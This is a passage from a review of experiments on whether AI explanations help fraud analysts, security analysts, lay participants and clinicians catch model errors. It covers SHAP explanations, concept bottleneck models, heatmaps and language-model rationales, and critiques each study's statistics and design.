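These results don't rule out an effect of explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the standard error of the share that analysts rejected is about six percentage points. The share was roughly ten points lower with real explanations than with the score alone. That difference may be chance, and since the same drop occurred with random features, the content of the explanations is probably not the cause. The conditions also ran one after another, so the analysts may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on. Practice probably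 doesn't explain the slower decisions, since it usually makes people faster.

### Why the two fraud studies reached different conclusions

Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues, in their later study, say that the gain was significant. The two studies agree more about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, because neither found a reliable improvement in decisions.

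The studies disagree more about whether analysts do better without the model, and the share of fraud in the sample explains part of this. In the 2021 study, the analysts approved about three quarters or more of the payments in every condition, which leads to many mistakes when half are fraudulent. With the same rejection rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 77.0% with data only, 72.1% with the score, and 78.1% to 80.5% with explanations. Data only would no longer be the most accurate condition.

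But the score still looks harmful in this recalculation, so the analysts must have behaved differently in the second study or had different payments to judge. With the score, they rejected 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022. The option to escalate doubtful payments could have helped, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic fraud rate may have skewed the analysts' decisions in the first study. Because so much changed at once, the two studies can't show which change mattered most.

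The score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, mostly because analysts rejected fewer honest payments. The retailer loses far more from a missed fraud than from a rejected honest payment, so regret, the money measure, fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. The researchers also calculated regret with many other sets of weights, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

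### Four explanation styles for security alerts

Security analysts have a similar job, since they decide which of the possible attacks flagged by software are real. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with an AI recommendation. Each person judged four alerts with each of four styles of explanation:

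- **Confidence:** bars and colours showing how likely the AI thought a threat was.
- **Written rationale:** two or three sentences going from an observation to a conclusion.
- **Counterfactual:** a statement of what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats, sometimes with sliders to test other changes.
- **Hybrid:** a confidence bar with a rationale that the person could open.

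| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Unlike in the fraud studies, the type of explanation seemed to matter a lot. Analysts made significantly more correct decisions with either hybrid or counterfactual explanations than with a confidence score or a rationale alone. If these results hold up, showing a score and a rationale together works better than showing just one.

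The evidence is weak, however. With four alerts per style, a participant's accuracy could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and such scores normally vary a lot by chance. If each answer were an independent success or failure, averages like these would give an F statistic of about 3, which is borderline significant. The paper reports 18.4, which would require participants to have been remarkably alike.

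The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any style was better than none. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether their trust matched its accuracy. The accuracy figures combine results for right and wrong recommendations. Rajhans says that novices over-trusted written rationales, but doesn't report how often they accepted wrong ones. Rajhans acknowledges that the sample was small and the tasks simulated, and calls for studies in working security centres.

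### Wrong verdicts in a phishing queue

A much larger experiment does separate right and wrong outputs. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that checks emails reported as phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). In the experiment, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a file with a short written rationale.

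The AI made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. For example, he made an email that impersonated Microsoft look harmless by changing the verdict to "not malicious" and attaching the rationale for a genuine Microsoft email. Each analyst's queue had one wrong verdict of each kind. The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the AI's verdict.

| AI's verdict | Analysts without AI | Analysts with verdict and rationale |
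|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", right | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the "malicious" verdicts, because neither difference in the top two rows was significant. The "not malicious" verdicts did persuade analysts, who agreed with them more often both when the verdicts were right and when they were wrong. d′ fell from 1.34 to 1.18, so the analysts showed no sign of getting better at telling right "not malicious" verdicts from wrong ones.

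The experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict. Analysts who never opened the file still saw the verdict, and Bono had told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which is a good reason to agree. He had also made sure that nothing in a planted rationale obviously conflicted with the email, so a close reading would rarely have exposed the mistake.

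Bono recommends closing "not malicious" emails automatically, partly because analysts would usually agree with the AI anyway. Automatic closing would save a lot of time, but it would miss every wrong "not malicious" verdict, whereas the analysts caught 54% of them.

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) report on a survey of 248 people and 24 interviews. Security analysts said they were willing to accept explained outputs from a less accurate model if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. These are stated views, but the phishing results suggest that explanations can persuade analysts in practice too.

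### Why an explanation may add little to the data and score

The results in fraud are probably weak because the explanations contain little new information about the payment. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter describe how the model used data that the analyst can already see. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may also pick up the same signals as the analysts. If so, an experienced analyst spends several seconds reading, for example, that a new phone is suspicious, which she already knew. The outcomes of similar past cases would give her new information, because they aren't on her screen, and they may bear directly on whether the alert is real.

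Payments also reach the review queue because their scores are inconclusive, so an accurate explanation will often list some features that point to fraud and others that point away from it. The analyst still has to decide which features matter more.

Explanations could still help by directing attention, especially when there is too much data to read. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which parts of a network alert to look at and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. With it, thirteen non-experts were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster. The study didn't test the suggestions and the SHAP evidence separately, and professionals may already know where to look. One of the three fraud analysts did say explanations pointed to data worth checking, but another stopped using them when they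 didn't make sense.

Expert judgement may also depend less on explicit reasons than explanation designers assume. In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. People who can judge alarms correctly without knowing the cause may not need a list of reasons to decide, although they might need one to justify the decision to somebody else.

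The fraud analysts got no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't learn when to trust an explanation. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations they could easily check against other data, and for a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

### The missing experiment on concepts

There appears to be no published experiment in which fraud or security analysts checked alerts with and without concept explanations, even though researchers designed JOEL and ConceptDistil for this job.

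The results for feature attribution may not carry over to concepts. A concept such as "suspicious delivery" is closer to what the interviewed analysts asked for, because they can check it against the customer's history. It can also add information that isn't on the screen, because a model that learns concepts from many analysts' labels reflects some of their judgement, while SHAP only describes how the model used the payment data. This information would be most useful to a new analyst, but only if the concept predictions were accurate, and JOEL's mostly were not.

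When the fraud analysts had extra lines to read, they took longer to decide and felt surer of their decisions, but their decisions were no better. Concept explanations might have the same effect, because they also add a few lines to a screen that already shows the data and a score.

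## Experiments on concept explanations

The closest study to the missing experiment on fraud or security analysts asked members of the public to judge whether emails were phishing attempts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report it in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, along with a bird-identification test. The two tests had 705 participants in total. When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, they simulated the human corrections and acknowledged that definitive evidence of a benefit would need careful studies with people. Only a few such studies exist so far, and most of them recruited lay participants.

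### Two tasks and four kinds of help

In the email task, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the bird task, 342 people decided whether a photo showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person worked under one of four conditions:

- **No help:** only the email or photo.
- **Label only:** the model's answer as well.
- **Fixed concepts:** the answer and six boxes, coloured blue if the model had detected that concept and grey if it hadn't.
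- **Editable concepts:** the same display, but clicking a box switched the concept on or off and updated the model's answer.

Three of the six concepts in each task point to one answer and three to the other.

| Answer | Concepts that point to it |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | Problem alert, time pressure, attachment to open |
| Legitimate email | Update notification, operational tone, request for a reply |
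| Le Conte's sparrow | Warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Savannah sparrow | Crested head, white throat, striped chest |

The bird concepts are easier to check than the email concepts. When two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present, they agreed 90% of the time for the birds and 74% for the emails. People can see whether a bird has stripes on its chest, but they may reasonably disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

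Each participant judged ten items and got no feedback. The model had labelled eight correctly, so a participant who always followed it would score 80%. It was much worse at detecting some of the concepts. In the email test set, it found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply.

### Overall accuracy

| | No help | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
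|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email task, overall accuracy was significantly higher with all three kinds of AI help than with no help. In the bird task, it was significantly higher only in the two concept conditions. Neither concept condition had significantly higher accuracy than the label alone in either task.

Even the small differences may not come from the model's findings. Only the concept groups received instructions that listed the six concepts and explained which answer each one supports. Participants could use a fact from this list, such as that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow, without any help from a model. A printed checklist might have worked just as well, but no group received one on its own.

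The attention checks also removed different numbers of people from the bird groups, with 130 removed from the no-help group, 38 from the label-only group, 19 from the fixed-concept group and nine from the editable-concept group. If the people who passed were more careful, the no-help group ended up with the most careful participants, which would make the AI look less useful than it was. Bogani and colleagues suggest instead that people without AI help missed the instructions hidden in the text because they were not used to reading that part of the screen.

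### When the model was wrong

On emails that the model had labelled wrongly, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). Both groups accepted about 87% of correct labels, as calculated from the overall averages, so the concepts did not make people more suspicious of those. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished correct labels from wrong ones, was therefore higher with the concepts (about 1.6) than without them (about 1.3), as expected if the explanations helped.

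This is the best evidence so far that concepts can help people catch errors, but it is fragile. The editable-concept group saw the same six boxes, but its accuracy on these emails fell between the other two groups and was not significantly different from either. The wrong labels also came from a pool of only six emails, so other emails might have given a different result.

People without help did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts. The concepts may therefore have kept people from being misled by a wrong label without making them better at spotting phishing.

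The bird results look quite different:

| | No help | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct when the model was wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

(The approximate figures are worked back from rounded averages and could be off by about five points.)

None of the differences in the second row was significant, although the difference between no help and fixed concepts was close (p = 0.058). All three kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right and apparently less accurate when it was wrong. This is the pattern of overreliance, and showing fixed concepts did not reduce it.

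This result is disappointing because the bird task should have been close to ideal for checking concepts. The researchers chose photos in which all the relevant body parts were visible. The model's last step classified all 59 test photos correctly when given the dataset's own concept labels, so the model's mistakes came from misread concepts. A person who compared all six boxes with the photo could have found most of these errors.

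### Who corrected the concepts

| Editable-concept group | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people switched | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people switched | 9% | 5% |
| People who never switched a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items where they switched one | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on other items | 83% | 79% |

People were more likely to switch a concept when it was wrong, as intended, but they left most wrong concepts alone. This was partly because a third of the participants never clicked a box, but even the others corrected only about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

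Switching right concepts can also cancel out the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 email concepts are wrong. At the email task's rates in the table, people would correct about four of the 20 wrong concepts and switch about seven of the 80 right ones. At the bird task's rates, they would correct about seven and wrongly switch about four. This may help explain why corrections were associated with higher accuracy only in the bird task. Some of the "wrong" switches in the email task may be reasonable disagreements about vague concepts.

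When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never clicked a box, the editable-concept group's accuracy in the bird task rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). Its accuracy on photos that the model had mislabelled rose from 60% to 65%. They conclude that concept bottleneck models deliver their full benefit only when people interact with them.

But people chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful. The label-only group probably included careless people too, but they had nothing to click, so the researchers couldn't identify and remove them. Removing careless people from only one group makes that group look better even if clicking does nothing.

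Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement, but doubt that it explains all of it, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement in the email task. Their supplementary tables weaken that argument. Compared with no help, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer in the email task by 1.65 before the exclusion and by 2.04 after it. In the bird task, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Accuracy went up in both tasks, as it would if the people who clicked were more careful.

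### Wrong concepts beside right labels

A misread concept can also make a person reject a correct answer. Suppose the model correctly labels a bird "Savannah sparrow" but the "striped chest" box is grey. A viewer who can see the stripes might conclude that the model is unreliable and choose the other species. If the boxes are editable, she can switch on "striped chest" and see that the answer stays the same.

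An exploratory analysis of the bird data fits this account. It covered only photos with correct labels, which had at most two misread concepts each. Each additional misread concept multiplied the odds that people accepted the label by 0.72 when the concepts were fixed and by 1.21 when people could edit them. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was (p = 0.042). This evidence is too weak to establish that misread concepts reduce trust in correct labels, but it suggests that editing changes how people respond to misread concepts.

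The people who used the editing feature also seemed to become a little more sceptical of the model. They were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that it could do the task better than a novice, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other trust questions or in overall trust.

### Doctors who could correct the model

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed experts concepts they could edit. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photos and decided whether the patient had melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten photos.

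All twelve doctors could change a concept's value with a slider, and half of them also saw heatmaps. Seven doctors made changes, in 32 of the 120 cases. In the 88 cases where nobody changed a concept, the doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time, above its accuracy of 70%. In the other 32 cases, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time.

Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors over-trusted the model when they didn't adjust its concepts, and that adjusting them brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But the doctors chose which cases to adjust. A doctor who already disagrees with the model's answer has a good reason to use the sliders, so the disagreement may have led to the adjustments rather than resulted from them. The significance test (p = 0.03, one-tailed) also appears to treat the 120 cases as independent, even though they came from twelve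 people.

A doctor can agree with a model about 70% of the time without trusting it appropriately. If the model is right about seven photos out of ten, the doctor could agree with it on seven and still accept all three of its mistakes.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 points after the doctors changed concepts. But this figure includes matches with any answer the model gave, before or after the changes, so it could only stay the same or go up. Agreement with the model's final answer was 66%, the same as at the start. Only 14 of the 93 slider adjustments changed the model's answer. Unlike in Koh and colleagues' simulation, the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve when these doctors adjusted the concepts, although the concept values often improved.

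On average, the doctors were right in 78% of cases and the model in 70%, and the doctors agreed with the model in 78%. Because there were only two possible answers, this means that the doctors accepted about 90% of the model's right answers and rejected about half of its wrong ones.

The experiment can't show whether half is good because it had no comparison groups without editable concepts, a criticism Bogani and colleagues also make. A group of doctors working without the model would have shown whether it helped at all. A label-only group would have shown what the concepts added, and a group with fixed concepts would have shown whether the ability to correct them mattered. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, but with seven people in one group and five in the other, the comparison is almost uninformative.

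### Blackjack players

In a second experiment, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the model suggested the best move 98.9% of the time. The other did so 81.3% of the time, because they had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. The researchers scored each move against a standard strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect the scores.

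| Share of moves that were best | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players made significantly better moves with concepts (p = 0.042, one-tailed), but they also followed the model more often. They took the more accurate model's suggestions 84.5% of the time with concepts and 79.8% without. For the less accurate model, the figures were 73.9% and 70.4%. Following a model that is right 98.9% of the time is almost bound to help, and the paper does not report how often players accepted bad suggestions.

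Of the 52 players who could correct concepts, 23 did. With the less accurate model and no heatmaps, those who made corrections chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the more accurate model, those who made corrections chose it less often (83.8%, compared with 86.6%). Across all groups, players who made corrections did not do significantly better, and again they were a self-selected group.

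The players tended to correct the concepts that the model had misread. Over time, they made fewer changes to correctly read concepts but kept changing the misread ones at about the same rate. The sliders may have made corrections harder than necessary. Bogani and colleagues point out that the dealer's card either is a ten or isn't, so a slider position halfway between has no clear meaning.

The study had no group without AI help. Each player played the first game without the model, but comparing that game with the 14 later ones would mix the effect of the model with the effect of practice.

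### Dermatologists who saw the reasons second

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with experts for *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They compared giving dermatologists a diagnosis alone with giving them a diagnosis and reasons. First, 76 dermatologists examined 16 close-up images of melanomas and ordinary moles with only the system's diagnosis. They then examined the same images with added text that named the features behind the diagnosis and markings that showed where those features were. The system builds on an earlier concept bottleneck model trained on dermatologists' explanations.

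The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image out of 16. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Some of the improvement may come from seeing the images twice, because the version with reasons always came second. The dermatologists could also have improved by agreeing with the system more often, because its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from its main dataset, higher than their score with its help. The accuracy result doesn't separate cases where the system was right from cases where it was wrong.

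Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system. They apparently considered its answer in those cases, though looking longer doesn't mean they reached the right conclusion.

### Concepts shown as pictures

Some methods present a concept as a set of similar images and leave the viewer to work out what they have in common. Two experiments tested how well people do this with railway scenes. In both, a simulated AI decided whether a person near the tracks in a photo was in danger, and five other images showed what it had supposedly detected in the photo. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

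Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, wanted to know whether people can tell a useful generalisation from a mistake. If the photo shows someone walking on the tracks, images of people doing various things on the tracks would suggest that the AI has grasped what matters. Images of people who are all standing on the tracks would suggest that it has misread the action. These are the average ratings from 33 participants, across six kinds of scene:

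| Example for a photo of someone walking on the tracks | Rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalisation no higher than the consistent mistake, and rated both lower than an exact match. They gave much lower ratings when the images showed the person in the wrong position relative to the tracks. So they noticed when the most important feature was misrepresented, but gave the AI no credit for ignoring a less important detail.

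That isn't necessarily a failure of understanding, since participants may have thought the exact action was unimportant and so had little reason to rate the two imprecise versions differently. Many also seemed to assume that the images in a good set should look alike, since they often criticised the sets for being inconsistent. Müller suggests that a verbal label, such as "being on tracks", could make a generalisation easier to recognise.

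In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested the opposite problem, an AI that relies on something irrelevant. If all five images have the same background as the photo, the background probably influenced the decision, and the AI may fail in other settings. The 59 participants watched an instruction video explaining that images could be too similar and why that is a problem.

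| Feature | Rating when all images matched the photo | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People did not penalise the AI for relying on the background. The difference in the last row is not significant, but when the images showed the wrong distance, participants significantly preferred a matching background. They rewarded the AI for getting something right, even though it had apparently used the scenery instead of the distance to the tracks. Only five of the 59 participants gave ratings at least five points higher when the background varied.

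A reviewer could make the same mistake with a model warning or alert that comes with example images. She might be reassured because the images resemble the case in front of her, even though they resemble it in a way that shouldn't matter. Real examples would be harder to judge, because the shared feature might be sunny weather or a rural setting instead of an identical background.

Neither experiment measured whether the concept images helped people catch the AI's errors. Participants decided whether the AI was right before they saw the images, so the images couldn't change that decision. Lay people may also judge these scenes differently from train drivers, who pay more attention to what a person is doing and seems to intend.

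### Why easier concepts did not catch more errors

| Experiment | Participants | Were the concepts easy to check? | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 lay people | Often debatable | 68% with fixed concepts, 55% with the label alone |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 342 lay people | Yes | No significant difference |
| Furby and colleagues, skin | 12 doctors and trainees | Familiar terms, but one photo per case | About half, with nothing to compare it to |
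| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | 104 lay people | Yes | Not reported separately |
| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | Familiar diagnostic features | Not separated in the accuracy result |
| Müller; Müller and Klausing | 33 and 59 lay people | No, because the images had no names | Not measured |

Bogani and colleagues recommend concept bottleneck models for tasks that people find difficult, with concepts that are objective and easy to identify. The results on overall accuracy in the bird task fit this advice, especially among the people who used the editing feature. But the only significant improvement in catching errors came in the email task, which was more familiar and had vaguer concepts.

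Familiarity with the subject may matter more than how clear-cut the concepts are. Most people have seen enough emails to have some idea of what a scam looks like. If the explanation lists "time pressure", they might reread the message and notice that the deadline is ordinary. Few people have an opinion about sparrows to compare with the model's answer, so they may accept it without checking the boxes, even though checking would be easy. This is a guess based on one marginal result, and the two tasks differed in many other ways.

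If it is right, fraud analysts should be better placed than the bird group, because they know their field and can question both a concept and the alert. But they may gain less than the email group did, because some of that group's advantage could have come from learning which signs to look for, and analysts already know these. Analysts would also have to check the concepts. People who could correct the bird concepts left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged, even though the answer was visible in the photo.

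## Experiments with clinicians given wrong AI advice

Clinicians should be harder to mislead than the people who identified sparrows, because they can compare an explanation with what they learned in training. Several teams have tested this by giving clinicians wrong AI diagnoses with explanations. The explanations were heatmaps, text or example images, and none came from a concept-based method, but some of the text named clinical findings, much as a list of concepts would.

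### Heatmaps of a biased model

Some regulators have asked for explanations in medical AI so that clinicians can spot a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for another three. About half also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

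The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
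|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and this gain was not significant (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). So the heatmaps might undo more than half of the loss, but they almost certainly don't undo all of it. There is also no sign that they made the biased predictions more persuasive.

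The clinician had to notice that the heatmap's bright areas were over bone, realise that bone density reflects age and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

### Right and wrong explanations of right and wrong advice

A model's explanations are usually better when its answer is right. So if an explanation makes people agree with right answers, it is hard to know whether they judged its content or were persuaded just by having one. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities in *Fool Me Once?* by rating the advice and the explanation independently.

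Eighty-five doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested a condition, such as pneumonia, for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. The participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

Three experienced radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Even a wrong suggestion could get a high rating. For example, a text might accurately describe a cloudy patch that would fit pneumonia, although the patient had something else. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

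| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

If people judge an explanation by its content, a poor one should make them doubt the AI and a good one should make them agree with it. If the format is persuasive in itself, they should agree more often even when the content is poor.

People tended to agree with the AI when its explanation was text alone. When the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text alone gave the best results, because people agreed anyway. Pairing a wrong suggestion with a relatively correct text was misleading and especially harmful, as people agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than with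 no explanation.

Text and a heatmap together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). In these cases, people given both were right about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a heatmap alone, 77% for no explanation and 76.5% for text alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, people generally did better without an explanation. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

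An explanation can therefore help people catch errors if it looks bad when the answer is wrong. That may happen more often in practice than in this experiment, because the researchers chose cases so that every level of explanation quality was well represented. Some differences lost significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in the matching cases remained significant.

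The participants liked text best and heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that followed their preferences would have chosen text, the format that led to the worst results when the AI was wrong.

Poor heatmaps seemed to help these participants spot errors, while the heatmaps of bone density barely helped the hospital clinicians. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, and doubled the pay of the best performers. This may have led participants to check the heatmaps for mistakes and so notice more than clinicians who were thinking about a patient.

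### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared lay people with physicians. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some people also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

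| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every explanation that increased the gain from correct advice also increased the loss from wrong advice, as would be expected if the explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Written text still produced the largest overall improvement (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the answer alone) because the AI was usually right. With these effects, text would be better than the answer alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

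The text rarely invented features and more often cited a standard sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole "melanoma", and the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader who checked the photo might well have become more convinced of the wrong answer.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name the skin condition in each photo without a list of options or the patient's history. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

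Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with written text, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The 95% confidence interval ranges from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice, but the small change is weak evidence of this, because accuracy that starts near 11.5% has little room to fall. For example, a physician might first diagnose a Lyme disease rash as eczema, then switch to pityriasis rosea because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has accepted wrong advice, but her accuracy is unchanged because both answers are wrong.

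The researchers also tested 320 medical students to compare people with different levels of training on the same task. They called a person "deferential" if all of the person's correct answers were on photos that the AI had also got right. More students than physicians were deferential (p = 0.037). But the label also applies to people who find the task hard. If physicians had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photo and never looked at the AI's answers, about 70% to 80% of them would still count as deferential, because they would be wrong on all of the two or three photos that the AI got wrong. Students who know less dermatology would get the label even more often.

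The written text did have one apparent benefit for physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with it than with no AI, even when the AI was wrong. For lay people, text made the match worse when the AI was wrong. A physician with well-judged confidence knows when to ask for a second opinion, which could prevent harm even if her first answer is no better. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of a program that identifies genetic syndromes from faces, found a similar tendency. Explanations seemed to raise confidence after correct predictions and lower it after wrong ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

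### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A second large experiment from 2026 seems to contradict the skin study, because experts did best with a long written explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats:

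- **Short answer:** one diagnosis with little or no reasoning.
- **List:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief comment on each.
- **Step by step:** one diagnosis with detailed reasoning from the patient's symptoms and scans.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (p = 0.040). Neither the short answer nor the list was significantly better than no AI.

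The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, this means the first diagnosis. Where there is a range, the figure depends on whether the explanation was right.

| Format | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
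| Step by step | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors. It helped more than the list did, but not more than the short answer. The percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 28% with the short answer. They followed about 92% and 89% of right diagnoses, respectively. Radiologists therefore distinguished right from wrong diagnoses about equally well with the two formats (d′ of about 1.9 and 1.8).

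The whole accuracy advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer seems to come from cases where the model was right. Radiologists correctly agreed with the model in about 74% of all cases with step-by-step reasoning and 67% with the short answer, a gap as large as the total difference in accuracy. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the short answer.

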